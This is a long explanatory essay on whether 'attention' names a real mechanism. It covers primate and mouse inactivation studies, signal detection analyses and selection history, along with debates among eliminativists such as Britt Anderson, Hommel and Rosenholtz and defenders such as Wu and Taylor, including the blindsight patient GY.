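The superior colliculus, a structure at the top of the midbrain, helps steer the eyes and head. Researchers had assumed that it contributes to attention by boosting activity in visual cortex. In 2012 Alexandre Zénon and Richard Krauzlis tested this in macaques that had to detect a change in motion at a cued place. They temporarily silenced neurons in the colliculus by injecting the drug muscimol, and recorded from two areas of visual cortex that respond to motion.

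The monkeys became much worse at the task, yet the neurons in both areas still boosted their response to the attended motion by as much as before. So this boost is not enough for attention to guide behaviour. It may still be necessary, since the experiment did not remove it.

The frontal eye fields also contribute to attention. Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, used injections to silence each structure in turn in monkeys doing a similar task. They compared the strength of the injections by measuring how much each one disturbed eye movements. Silencing either structure could impair attention, but silencing the colliculus did so with half as much disturbance to eye movements.

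Later experiments complicate the 2012 result. *Spatial Attention Deficits Are Causally Linked to an Area in Macaque Temporal Cortex* reports that silencing either structure reduced attention-related activity in several parts of cortex, most of all in a small region on the floor of a groove in the temporal lobe. Attention affects neurons there more strongly, with a median of 0.11 on a standard index, compared with about 0.05 in the two motion areas. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* reports that, in two macaques, attention-related activity in the caudate, part of the basal ganglia deep in the brain, also depends on the colliculus. Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS during inactivation of the SC*, say that silencing the colliculus also weakens the effects of attention on neurons in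 the frontal eye fields and the temporal region.

The colliculus in turn depends on cortex. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) silenced the relay that carries signals from the eyes to visual cortex. Neurons in the macaque colliculus almost stopped responding to visual stimuli, but they still fired with eye movements. The midbrain and cortex are therefore not self-contained attention systems. Still, damage to this network can ruin performance while sparing the best-known neural sign of attention, which is evidence against equating that sign with attention.

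### Seeing better and reporting more readily

A sentry who spots more intruders on the left might see better on that side, or might just be readier to raise the alarm about anything that moves there. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate, which is how often someone reports a target that is present, and the false alarm rate, which is how often they report one that is absent. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well they tell targets from non-targets. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence they require before reporting a target, and a lower value means they report more readily. If z converts a rate into its position on a standard bell curve, then:

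d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

In this invented example, the sentry's hit rate rises from 69% to 84% in two different ways:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Reports more readily | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sees better | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

Luo and Maunsell (2015), in *Neuronal Modulations in Visual Cortex Are Associated with Only One of Multiple Components of Attention*, first gave two macaques a standard attention task. Both sensitivity and criterion changed at the attended location, and the change in criterion accounted for most of the improvement. Hit rates alone therefore can't separate the two effects in such a task.

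The experimenters then designed a task to change criterion and sensitivity separately. The monkey briefly saw two striped patches, and after a short delay another patch appeared in one of their places. The monkey had to look at the new patch if its stripes had a new orientation, and wait if they didn't. To change the criterion at one place, the experimenters altered the reward for spotting a change relative to the reward for correctly waiting. To change sensitivity, they made the total reward about five times larger at one place than at the other.

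Electrodes recorded how neurons in V4 responded. The table gives an index of the difference between conditions for each monkey, where 0 means no difference.

| Measure in V4 | Criterion changed | Sensitivity changed |
|---|---|---|
| Firing while the patches were visible | 0.006 and 0.002 | 0.060 and 0.028 |
| Firing during the delay | 0.009 and 0.004 | 0.109 and 0.078 |
| Noise correlation | 0.040 and 0.057 | −0.295 and −0.198 |

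All the values in the sensitivity column differed significantly from zero, but none in the criterion column did. Luo and Maunsell concluded that attention is not a unitary process. They considered using the word only for changes in sensitivity, but objected that this would exclude much of what researchers study as attention, including the selection of memories and responses.

They also proposed an explanation for the 2012 result. If the colliculus controls the criterion and visual cortex controls sensitivity, then silencing the colliculus should harm performance without affecting visual cortex. In an earlier experiment, silencing the colliculus had shifted monkeys' criterion but not their sensitivity.

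The division between brain areas is less clear than this suggests. In another task, monkeys attended to one place while planning an eye movement to a different one. V4 activity at the attended place varied with their bias towards reporting a target, not with their sensitivity. Luo and Maunsell reported in 2018 that neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex, further forward in the brain, change their activity with either sensitivity or bias. There is good evidence that the two can be separated, but which areas handle each seems to depend on the task.

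Task design has misled researchers before. Xia and colleagues describe early experiments in which covert attention enhanced activity in parietal cortex but not in the colliculus or frontal eye fields, which suggested that the colliculus and frontal eye fields only controlled eye movements. But the monkeys in those experiments were dividing their attention between two places. In later experiments, monkeys attended to just one of several objects, and attention had strong effects in all three structures.

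### Alertness and selection

Xia and colleagues describe a link between arousal, such as the sentry's alertness, and selective attention, such as choosing between two voices. Small columns of neurons in visual cortex switch between phases of vigorous and faint firing. When an animal is more aroused, as its wider pupils indicate, the vigorous phases last longer. They also last longer when the animal attends to one place, but only in the columns that respond to that place. Xia and colleagues suggest that arousal and attention use the same circuits, with arousal acting globally and attention locally.

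That is the best neural evidence for grouping the sentry's alertness with the party guest's selective attention, but experimenters can vary the two separately. Ghosh and Maunsell (2022), in *Neuronal correlates of selective attention and effort in visual area V4*, varied how selectively monkeys attended independently of how much effort they made overall. The two abilities may also differ in their chemistry. Acetylcholine helps regulate arousal, and Veith, Quigley and Treue (2021), in *Cholinergic manipulations affect sensory responses but not attentional enhancement in macaque MT*, injected drugs that mimic or block it into an area of monkeys' visual cortex that processes motion. The drugs changed how neurons responded to stimuli, but not how much attention boosted those responses.

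### Other triggers and other species

Attention that follows a person's goals and attention that a conspicuous object attracts also overlap only partly in the brain. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment that silenced part of monkeys' parietal cortex. Neurons in the frontal eye fields still responded normally to an object on its own, but they responded much less to an object that differed in colour from those around it. The monkeys' gaze was also less drawn to conspicuous parts of pictures on the affected side. This ties parietal cortex to attention that objects attract, whereas the usual account of the human brain assigns much of parietal cortex to the network for goal-directed attention.

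Some cases fit neither category. In *Reward history guides focal attention in whisker somatosensory cortex* (2025), mice became better at detecting a touch on a whisker shortly after a touch on the same whisker had led to a reward. Touches on every whisker were equally strong and equally rewarded, so neither conspicuousness nor a sensible strategy explains the improvement.

The clearest similarity across species is the link between attention and the control of gaze. Circuits that prepare eye or head movements also influence visual or auditory processing in monkeys, humans, barn owls and mice. This supports a shared mechanism for attending to places, but it is weaker evidence about attending to a colour, a memory or a rule, which have no location to look at.

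Recent experiments on mice identified neurons with an unusually specialised role in attention. In *Ancient midbrain inhibitory neurons control selective spatial attention* (2022), Kothari, You and colleagues trained mice on a version of the flanker task and silenced a small group of inhibitory neurons in the brainstem. The mice became highly distractible, and both their accuracy and their sensitivity fell when distractors were present, but they could still perceive a single target and make the right movements. These neurons shape activity in the colliculus, so disturbing the colliculus's computations can affect sensitivity as well as the criterion, at least in mice.

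The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026 (Paharia, 2026, *Ancient Brainstem Neurons That Help The Brain Ignore Distractions*). Shreesh Mysore, who led the work, told Johns Hopkins (2026) that humans probably have these brainstem neurons too, but that their role in human attention is still a hypothesis.

An old circuit does not necessarily have a fixed function, though. *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus Depend on Learned Behavioral Relevance* (2026) compared mice trained on different tasks. Several neural signs of attention in the colliculus, including some that researchers usually consider innate, depended on what the mice had learned to treat as relevant.

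### How finely to describe a mechanism

Much of the disagreement comes from describing mechanisms at different levels of detail. In the party guest, the Stroop volunteer and a mouse ignoring distractors, several signals compete and something favours one of them, but a more detailed description that names the cells and their connections does not fit all three.

In both mice and monkeys, signals from frontal cortex can strengthen responses in visual cortex, but the circuits seem to differ. In mice, the frontal neurons mainly excite inhibitory cells that suppress other inhibitory cells, and this reduces the inhibition of neurons that respond to the stimulus. In monkeys, the frontal neurons seem to connect mostly to excitatory cells directly. The frontal areas involved are probably not anatomical counterparts either.

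Even people doing the same task can differ in how their brains do it. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers learned to change the balance of alpha waves, a slow brain rhythm, between the two sides of their parietal cortex. This shifted their attention to one side. Some volunteers increased the rhythm on one side of the brain, others reduced it on the opposite side, and some did both, with similar benefits.

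The right level of detail depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The coarse description is enough to predict that a distractor will interfere less when the animal knows what to look for. To predict the effect of a drug that acts on one type of inhibitory cell, a researcher needs to know how the cells are connected, and a result from mice may not carry over to monkeys.

Luo and Maunsell expect attention to be divided into distinct kinds, as memory was. Researchers once thought that memory was spread fairly evenly across the cortex, but they now link memory for facts and events, habits, and learned fears to different brain structures. The comparison is reasonable, though attention has not yet been divided so cleanly. Luo and Maunsell acknowledge that the biological differences between its supposed varieties are rarely as sharp as the conceptual ones.

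Coarse descriptions cover too much. An animal's urges to flee and to feed may also compete, and a noise may determine which one it acts on, but few people would call the outcome attention. Coarse descriptions can also leave cases out. Competition covers the guest and the volunteer but not the sentry, while longer phases of vigorous firing may link the guest to the sentry but have no established connection to the Stroop test. No mechanism neuroscientists have described so far clearly covers all three cases and excludes everything else.

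## Should scientists stop using the word "attention"?

If no known mechanism covers the party guest, the sentry and the Stroop volunteer, scientists could study each case separately and stop using the word "attention". Conceptual eliminativists recommend this. They argue that explanations in terms of attention are circular, that the word has too many meanings, that nobody can say where attention stops and other processes start, and that better explanations do without it. They do not rely only on the claim that attention is not a natural kind.

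### Circular explanations

In *There is no such thing as attention* (2011), the psychologist Britt Anderson argues that using attention to explain the spatial cueing effect is circular. He accepts calling a faster response "attentional", but objects to saying that attention caused it when the response is the only evidence of that attention. He calls this reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing that acts.

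Anderson suggests deleting the word "attention" from an explanation to see whether anything is lost. In 1985 the psychologist Anne Treisman wrote that people make some visual discriminations automatically, without attention and across the whole scene at once, while others require focused attention and happen one at a time. The finding is the same without the references to attention. Something must explain why the two kinds of discrimination differ, but "attention" is only a placeholder for that explanation.

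Anderson makes the same complaint about a study that he and David Sheinberg published in 2008. Neurons in the temporal cortex fired more when a visual target appeared at a likely moment than at an unlikely one. Anderson had described this as an effect of "temporal attention", but the experiment only varied the delay before the target and how well the cues predicted it. Describing it as an effect of probability would have suggested testing whether firing rises in proportion to the reliability of the cues.

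Anderson doesn't think recording from more neurons will solve the problem. A researcher with no theory of pneumonia might notice that patients with it always have more bacteria, and conclude that pneumonia makes bacteria multiply. In the same way, someone who finds that neurons fire more when a monkey attends might conclude that attention causes the firing, when the firing could be part of attending.

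Richard Krauzlis and colleagues made a similar case in a 2014 article, *Attention as an effect not a cause*. They proposed that circuits centred on the basal ganglia help an animal settle on an estimate of its current situation, which it needs to choose what to do. Some sensory signals affect that estimate more than others, which makes it look as though a filter had picked them out. Hommel and colleagues add that researchers disagree about attention's role in the explanation. Some use the word for a bottleneck in the mind's capacity, and others for the means of coping with the bottleneck.

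The philosopher Wayne Wu accepts much of this but wants to keep the word. In *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis* (2025), he says that attention is what scientists are trying to explain and does not explain anything. On this view, circularity is a reason to stop citing attention as a mechanism, but not to stop talking about it. Physiologists explain digestion by acids and enzymes, and they still need the word "digestion" for the process those substances carry out.

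Some causal uses of the word are also defensible. Geneticists talked about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, and the idea was useful because it predicted the results of new crosses. A term for an unknown cause is empty only if it predicts nothing beyond the result that prompted it. Posner and colleagues' finding that people benefit from knowing where a letter will appear, but not which letter it will be, is a modest success of this kind. Circularity is therefore a fault of particular explanations, and researchers can avoid it by looking for evidence of attention other than the effect they want to explain.

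### Too many meanings

In 2017 Taylor and Peter Vickers, another philosopher, described what they called conceptual fragmentation, in which scientists discover that one term covers several different things and then argue about whether to keep it. Britt Anderson (2021), in *Stop Paying Attention to Attention*, says that "attention" has fragmented and that this justifies eliminating the term. He suspects that psychology is prone to fragmentation because it has so little theory to fix what its terms mean.

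Kaldas calls the term "definitionally promiscuous", and Anderson's 2011 article gives examples of its different meanings. An "attention deficit" suggests a quantity that someone can have too little of, trouble "disengaging" attention suggests something that points in a direction, and an "attention span" suggests a length of time. In 1999 two neuroscientists wrote that a good definition of visual attention in primates was the selection of targets for possible eye movements that could easily be cancelled. Anderson knew of nobody else who used that definition.

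The confusion can cause practical problems. Clinical psychologists study whether anxious people have an attentional bias towards threatening things, and whether training can reduce it. They measure this bias with several tasks, but Van Bockstaele and colleagues noted in a 2014 review that the measures often do not correlate with one another. Researchers who assume that all the tasks measure the same thing may think two studies contradict each other when they measured different things.

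Scientists could keep the word and say which kind of attention they mean. A report is unlikely to mislead anyone if it says that a drug reduced the spatial cueing effect but left vigilance unchanged. Taylor and Vickers themselves think that the case for dropping a term depends on the term and the discussion it is used in. "Attention" may be too vague for an experiment's conclusion but fine for a chapter heading. Taylor has also argued that the word can stay useful even if it has several meanings.

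Qualifiers don't always help, since "selective attention" and "alerting" also have several meanings. The likely substitutes, "selection", "priority" and "resources", are at least as vague as "attention", and a psychologist who switched to them could make all the same mistakes. The argument from fragmentation is a good reason for researchers to say which task and which effect they mean, whatever word they use.

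### Attention and intention

It is hard to qualify the word "attention" properly if nobody knows what it does and doesn't cover. Hommel and colleagues describe a long attempt to separate attention from intention in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain. Many researchers consider this region the core of an attention network. The activity of some of its neurons reflects where an animal is attending, and people with damage there often ignore one side of space. But the region is also closely connected to frontal areas that plan movements, and some of its neurons respond differently to the same object depending on what the animal is about to do. Temporarily silencing part of it biases an animal's free choices but not its decisions about visual evidence.

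Researchers tried to settle the debate by defining attention as what restricts the flow of information into the mind, and intention as the mind's output, a decision to do something. By 2019 the debate was in its fifth decade, and no experiment had clearly assigned the region to either.

Behavioural experiments also make it hard to separate attention from planning a movement. People discriminate shapes better at a place they are about to look at or reach for, even if they keep their eyes still while they reach. Preparing to grasp something makes it easier to spot an object of an odd size, while preparing to point makes it easier to spot one in an odd position. When people reach for a target, their hands often veer towards or away from other objects on the way, whereas they should move straight to the target if people finished selecting it before planning the reach. Several possible actions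 therefore seem to compete even after the movement has begun.

This is strong evidence against a sequence in which attention finishes before intention begins, but weaker evidence that the two are the same. Someone can study a painting without intending to touch it, or intend to phone a friend tomorrow without thinking about it now. A single brain region can also contribute to two activities, as the lungs contribute to both breathing and speech. Researchers who report that planning a grasp changes what people notice need some way to distinguish the plan from the noticing.

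Hommel and colleagues say that similar objections apply to "memory" and "emotion", and perhaps to "cognition" itself. A critic might say that the argument therefore proves too much, since psychologists could hardly write a paper without such words. Hommel, however, is willing to apply the argument broadly. In *Crisis, contextualized*, a response to a later debate on visual attention, Prasad and Hommel (2025) call for psychologists to abandon artificial subdivisions of cognition in general.

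### Selection history

Hommel and colleagues' other test case is the division of attention into an endogenous kind, which follows a person's goals, and an exogenous kind, which conspicuous objects trigger. Some findings fit neither. In 2011 the psychologist Brian Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote *There is no such thing as attention*) and his colleagues had people search for a conspicuous target among other objects. Sometimes one of the other objects had a feature that had earned the participants a reward in an earlier task. That object was neither conspicuous nor relevant to the search, yet it slowed people down. Such effects can last for months.

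In 2012 Edward Awh, Artem Belopolsky and Jan Theeuwes added a third influence to goals and conspicuousness: selection history, the effects of what a person has previously selected and been rewarded for. They proposed that all three feed into a priority map, which represents how strongly each part of a scene competes for processing.

Hommel and colleagues call this a patch. The map is supposed to combine the three influences, but the question was how the brain combines them. The influences also overlap. Someone who wants to grasp a cup notices its shape and orientation more than its colour, probably because they have learned from a lifetime of grasping which features matter. That looks like an effect of both a current goal and history.

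The third category also begins to split. People can select things without being rewarded, so selection and reward need separate treatment. Reward itself has several parts, since people respond differently to a high chance of winning and a low cost of failing, even when both raise the expected gain. In one set of rapid reaching tasks, people's movements were biased towards gains 100 milliseconds before they were biased away from losses. Hommel and colleagues compare this splitting with what happened to the theory, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, that attention is a limited mental resource. Researchers kept adding new kinds of resource to fit unexpected results, until the theory could no longer make systematic predictions.

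### One mechanism instead of three

Brian Anderson (2024) drew a different conclusion from the same problems in *Trichotomy revisited*. He agrees that three categories are not enough, because selection history includes at least learned links with reward and punishment, habits, and knowledge of where and how often things appear. But he thinks that all of these, as well as goals, work through memory. A person looking for a red book keeps a description of it active in memory, which strengthens the brain's response to red things. A past reward for finding blue things leaves a different sort of memory, which strengthens the response to blue things.

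Anderson no longer counts conspicuousness as a form of control. It is simply the strength of the signal that reaches the brain, which memories then raise or lower:

priority = strength of the sensory signal + adjustment from memory

Suppose a person is looking for something red, has previously been rewarded for finding blue things, and sees a flashing yellow light. In this invented example, the red object has the highest priority:

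| Object | Sensory signal | Adjustment from memory | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | +4 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | +2 | 5 |
| Flashing yellow | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the person stops looking for red, the red object's priority falls to 3, and the flashing light now has the highest priority. Anderson doesn't need a separate mechanism to explain why the light distracts the person. It does so because no memory is raising another object's priority above the light's.

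This theory accounts for the second test case better than a fourth category would. Researchers who find that their categories overlap can merge them and keep the general term. But the theory unifies less than the phrase "one mechanism" suggests. Anderson accepts that several memory systems are involved, including working memory and the systems for habits and emotional learning, so the single mechanism is a description of what they all do. The theory is also about which sights take priority, and it explains little about how the Stroop volunteer chooses between two answers or how the sentry stays awake. An eliminativist could add that memory and signal strength are the whole explanation, and that "attention" is again only a name for the outcome.

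### An evolutionary replacement

Hommel and colleagues try to start their own account from mechanisms. It begins more than 500 million years ago, with an early ancestor of vertebrates that turned away from shadows. Each eye sent signals to the opposite side of the midbrain, which drove movement so that a shadow on the left made the animal turn right. This part of the midbrain, the tectum, later evolved a map linking places around the animal to directions of escape.

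An animal can escape from two threats by averaging the directions that lead directly away from them. If one predator is 40 degrees to the left of straight ahead and another is 40 degrees to the right, the average is straight backwards, which is a good way to go. Averaging fails when the animal approaches things. With food at the same two places, the average direction leads between them, and the animal misses both. It has to choose one and suppress the other. A circuit can do this if the signals for the two actions inhibit each other, so that a small difference between them grows until the stronger signal completely suppresses the weaker one.

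Lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours about 550 million years ago, have both kinds of map. Electrically stimulating one part of their tectum produces escape movements, and stimulating another produces turning and approach. In mammals the tectum is called the superior colliculus, and silencing it disrupts attention in monkeys. Mammals evolved additional circuits in the cortex for reaching, grasping and other actions, each with its own competition between targets. Primates rely on sharp vision at the centre of their gaze for many of these actions, so choosing where to look became part of choosing what to do. Hommel and colleagues think that much of what psychologists call selective attention is this control of gaze.

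The account explains why selection happens without appealing to limited mental capacity or to attention. It works best for looking and reaching. The party guest is not moving toward the voice, and it isn't obvious how a circuit for choosing between two pieces of food came to choose between two conversations. Hommel and colleagues say they are offering a perspective, not yet a rival theory. Explaining where an ability came from also does not show that it needs no name, since biologists who trace the evolution of flight still use the word "flight".

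### Base rates, evidence and value

Britt Anderson's more mathematical replacement draws on Bayesian decision theory, which describes how someone should act on uncertain information. The theory uses base rates (how often each possibility occurs), evidence (how well the current signals fit each possibility) and value (what the person stands to gain or lose). Anderson points out that experimenters who study attention usually manipulate these three things, through cues, display clarity and rewards.

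The spatial cueing task, with an arrow that is right 80% of the time, shows how this works. Suppose that, at a given moment, a target is as likely as not to have appeared. Let E be the strength of the evidence at the target's place, meaning how many times more probable the signal there is if a target is present than if it is absent. If the other place gives no evidence either way, then:

odds that a target has appeared = p × E + (1 − p)

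Here p is the probability, given the cue, that a target would appear at that place. It is 0.8 on valid trials, 0.5 on neutral trials and 0.2 on invalid trials. Suppose E starts at 1 and doubles every 20 milliseconds, and the person presses the key when the odds reach 16 to 1.

| Trial | p | E needed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.8 | 19.75 | 86 ms |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 31 | 99 ms |
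| Invalid | 0.2 | 76 | 125 ms |

Valid cues speed up responses by 13 milliseconds, and invalid ones slow them by 26. The calculation correctly ranks the response times without using the concept of attention. Vincent, a psychologist at the University of Dundee, similarly argues that many effects of covert attention are by-products of combining noisy signals with expectations and knowledge of the situation.

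The calculation assumes that evidence builds up equally fast in both places. If a cue also improves vision at the cued place, evidence will build up faster there, and base rates alone can't explain that. Lecture slides from the Gershman Lab therefore describe two processes within the Bayesian framework. Expectation makes some stimuli more probable, and cues direct limited resources to important stimuli, which gives the brain more information about them. Adding the second process brings back something very like attention.

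Posner and colleagues found that people respond faster at the likely place only if a cue reminds them of it on every trial. An account based on base rates alone also has trouble explaining this result. The likely place is just as clear without the reminders, so the way people use a probability must change from moment to moment. A Bayesian could say that the expectation fades unless something refreshes it, but would then need to explain the refreshing, which is close to what Posner and colleagues meant by keeping attention on a place. Cues that predict nothing cause a similar problem because, as Anderson notes, some of them still affect responses even though the base rates in the experiment favour neither side. Perhaps people bring expectations from outside the laboratory, where sudden movements and other people's glances often matter, but researchers would have to measure those expectations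 separately.

Researchers can use value to make predictions that "attention" alone would not give them. In a 2007 experiment by Milstein and Dorris, people moved their eyes to one of two targets, and the experimenters varied the chance that each target would appear and the reward for looking at it. The two together predicted response times better than either did alone. People were also more likely to look at a distracting object by mistake when it appeared near a target with a high combined value.

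Anderson admits that this approach could become circular too. If researchers conclude that whatever people respond to fastest must be the most valuable, "value" explains the responses no better than "attention" did. They need to measure value or relevance independently of those responses. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi did this for surprise, which they defined as how far new information shifts a person's estimates of what is likely. Their measure predicted fairly well where people looked.

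Some of Anderson's evidence also sounds like attention under another name. In a 1977 study, people learned how likely a letter was to appear in each of several places. Three of the four participants detected letters about as well as a model that divided "search resources" optimally between the places. Psychologists have long used "attention" to mean, among other things, dividing a limited resource in this way. The Bayesian account usefully explains how people ought to divide the resource, but it still includes one.

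Vincent Di Lollo proposed replacing "attention" with a narrower term, "reentry". His case began with object substitution masking, in which a target appears briefly, surrounded by dots, and people often fail to see it if the dots stay on the screen after it disappears. Endel Põder explained this by saying that attention reaches the target's location too late, when only a degraded trace remains. *Reentrant processing mediates object substitution masking*, a reply to Põder, objects that this leaves the mechanism of attention unspecified and calls the word an "explanatory panacea". It prefers to explain masking by reentry, in which higher visual areas produce a tentative interpretation of what is there and send signals back to check it. If only the dots remain by then, the person sees them instead of the target. In 2018 Di Lollo generalised the point in an article calling attention a "sterile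 concept" and reentry a "fertile substitute". Reentry is certainly more specific, but using it to explain masking falls far short of explaining vigilance.

The replacements explain particular results better than "attention" does. None yet covers everything psychologists study under that name, and eliminativists would say that none should. Their position is consistent, but their case for dropping the word then depends on nobody needing to discuss those results together.

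### A year without the word

The vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz banned the word "attention" in her laboratory for a year, as she recounts in *Visual Attention in Crisis*. Members also had to avoid or clarify words such as "selection", and she discouraged explanations that mentioned "available resources" without saying what the resources were. She wanted to find out which results still needed something like attention to explain them.

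Some effects credited to attention may have another explanation. People take a long time to find a T among many Ls, and an influential theory by Treisman and Gelade held that they have to attend to each letter to see how its lines fit together. Rosenholtz attributes much of the difficulty to peripheral vision. Away from the centre of gaze, the visual system seems to keep only a statistical summary of each region, and the summary of a patch containing a T can be much like that of a patch of Ls. People may be taking in the whole display at once, but too coarsely to tell the letters apart.

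Other results follow from sensible decision-making. People search more accurately when a cue tells them that the target is one of a few marked items. Suppose that each item has a 5% chance of being mistaken for the target. With eight items, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With two, it is about 10%. The cue therefore improves accuracy even if the person sees every item only as well as before, because they can ignore the other six. In 1993 John Palmer and colleagues found that a model with unlimited capacity could explain their cued search results in this way.

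Some results held up even after the word "attention" was banned. People often do worse at two tasks together than at either alone, even when they are looking directly at what they have to judge. This would not happen if their capacity were unlimited. People busy with one task also miss unexpected objects that they would easily see if they were expecting them. In one well-known set of experiments, about a quarter of people missed even a conspicuous object. People also can't follow several tangled curves at once.

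Rosenholtz suggests that all these results come from a limit on the complexity of the tasks the visual system can perform. For example, making two yes-or-no judgements together requires a person to distinguish four possible combinations. On this view, everything people see results from some task they are performing, often without realising it. Rosenholtz adds that if choosing and performing a task counts as attention, then all perception requires attention. So the year ended with a new proposal about a limit like attention and a shorter list of results for it to explain. This outcome is good evidence for a temporary ban as a way of checking assumptions, but much weaker evidence for a permanent one.

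*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 30 commentaries on Rosenholtz's article. Several commentators rejected the idea of a crisis. Posner (2025), in *Building attention on a firm foundation*, says the field's existing foundation can accommodate the findings about visual search. Poth and Poth (2025), in *Spurious crisis versus sustainable science*, find the call for a new paradigm unwarranted. Kristjánsson and Chetverikov (2025), in *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously*, point to progress in understanding how the brain prioritises information. Chapman, Addleman and Störmer (2025), in *In defense of attention*, deny that a theory about the boundaries between decisions can replace selection in perception. Prasad and Hommel, by contrast, find Rosenholtz's solutions too timid. In her reply, *Toward a paradigm shift in visual attention* (2025), Rosenholtz says none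 of the commentaries countered the signs of crisis she had listed.

Banning the word "attention" would not necessarily remove the idea. In an experiment that Steven Most and Robert Astur reported in 2007, people drove through a virtual city, some following blue arrows and others gold ones, until a motorcycle veered into their path. Fewer people hit it when it matched the colour of their arrows. The motorcycle's colour did not make it any more or less part of the task, so a general limit on tasks does not explain the difference. A researcher can report this result without the word "attention" by saying that looking for blue things makes people better at noticing other blue things. But the report still describes people giving priority to one feature over another, which is what many psychologists mean by attending to a feature.

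### Who denies that attention exists?

The debate is less extreme than it sounds. The 2024 symposium at the Vision Sciences Society considered, in the terms of peer review, whether to accept the concept of attention, reject it or demand major revisions. Britt Anderson and Rosenholtz argued that scientists may be better off without the concept, while Wu argued for keeping it. Sarah Shomstein described results that fit existing categories of attention badly, and proposed adding a model in which many influences carry different weights. Alon Zivony, who organised the symposium, wanted to keep the concept but stop equating attention with selection at a single moment, and instead treat it as a process that unfolds alongside perception.

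Even Anderson, following the psychologist Donald Hebb, suggested that "attention" might be a useful label for results that sensory stimulation does not immediately explain, provided that everyone understands the label as marking something that still needs explaining. In 2011 he had called attention "a sort of mental phlogiston", after the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. The comparison is helpful because chemists gave up phlogiston but kept the word "combustion". Anderson denies that a thing called attention causes people to respond faster, but not that they respond faster or that some of these results deserve the adjective "attentional".

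| Author | Accepts the effects? | Is attention a cause? | What to do with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britt Anderson | Yes | No | Drop it as an explanation, perhaps keep it as a label |
| Hommel and colleagues | Yes | No, there is no single attention system | Drop it as the name of a system |
| Di Lollo | Yes | No, reentry does the work | Replace it |
| Rosenholtz | Yes, but fewer of them | Possibly, as a limit on tasks | Ban it for a time, then use it sparingly |
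| Krauzlis and colleagues | Yes | No | Keep it and define it |
| Wu | Yes | No | Keep it for what needs explaining |
| Brian Anderson | Yes | Yes | Keep it |

None of these authors denies that people follow one voice and ignore another, so none is an entity eliminativist in the full sense. Most of them agree that attention is not a cause, including two who keep the word. *Attention, the homunculus, and the Greek theater effect* (Morsella, Brauer and colleagues, 2025) also treats attention as an effect, arising from priority signals and from the tasks a person is set to perform. This view does little to settle whether scientists should keep the word. Several years after arguing that attention is an effect and not a cause, Krauzlis and three colleagues published the essay *What is attention?*, which defines it as the set of evolved brain processes that lead to adaptive and effective selection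 of behaviour.

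## Can "attention" have several meanings and still be a useful scientific term?

Psychologists could also keep the word "attention" and let it mean different things in different areas of research. Taylor argued in 2018 that they already do. In his view, psychologists have several concepts of attention, each suited to what a particular group of researchers wants to explain, and no general concept behind them is scientifically useful. His three examples come from research on executive attention, alerting, and attention without awareness.

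### GY and the unseen disc

The first example is a patient known as GY. A car accident at age eight damaged his left visual cortex and caused blindsight. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess better than chance whether something has appeared there. During an unrelated experiment, GY mentioned that he had been trying to pay attention to things in his blind area (Taylor 2015, *Consciousness and the Heterogeneity of Attention*). Robert Kentridge and two colleagues decided to test whether he could.

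In a study published in 1999, they gave GY a version of the spatial cueing task. While he kept his eyes on a fixed point, an arrow appeared in the part of his visual field where he saw normally and pointed to a place in his blind area. A small disc then appeared at that place, or elsewhere in the blind area, or not at all. When a tone sounded, GY pressed a button if he felt that a disc had been there. He responded faster, and no less accurately, when the arrow had pointed to where the disc appeared, yet he reported seeing none of the discs. The experimenters were surprised that he was also faster when the cue was a pair of bars inside the blind area, which he said he didn't see either.

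The philosopher Christopher Mole suggested, before changing his mind, that GY might have attended only to a region of space, which he was aware of, and not to the disc. A later experiment makes this unlikely. In *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz had GY judge the orientation of a bar. Cueing him to its location again made him faster without making him less accurate. The task required information about the bar itself, as well as about its location. GY was so sure he saw nothing that he at one point suggested there were no targets.

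The effect also occurs in people without brain damage. Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood, in *Attended but unseen*, tested four people with normal vision. A red disc and a green disc appeared briefly, followed by two rings that fitted exactly around them and made them invisible. Both rings were the same colour, and the participants pressed a button to say which. They were faster when an arrow had pointed to the disc that matched the rings. Because one red and one green disc were always present, the arrow could speed responses only by changing how people processed discs they could not see. Afterwards all four said they had seen no discs. In a second experiment, they did no better than chance at telling which of two displays contained the discs.

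Kentridge defines attention as using information to help with a task when many stimuli might supply the answer, which involves excluding some irrelevant ones. Taylor concludes that selection is central to Kentridge's concept. But the concept must be narrower than selection, because the eyes and early vision constantly select information without awareness. If that selection counted as attention, the experiments on the blindsight patient GY would not have been needed to show that attention can occur without awareness.

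### Conflict and readiness

Posner and his collaborators use the concept of executive attention to explain effortful self-control, including the control of emotions. Researchers use the concept of alerting to study attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, because some people with the disorder have trouble staying sensitive to their surroundings. Posner mentions conflict when he defines executive attention and sensitivity when he defines alerting, but he mentions selection only when he defines orienting. Some researchers who work with rats and mice write about "non-selective attention".

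People have to select information to do the tests. In the Attention Network Test, for example, they have to respond to the middle arrow and not its neighbours. Taylor argues that this doesn't show that attention is a kind of selection, because every psychological experiment requires some selection. If a concept included everything that its tests required, every concept in psychology would be a concept of selection. Someone who memorises words from a screen has to pick them out from the rest of the display, but nobody concludes that memory is a kind of selection.

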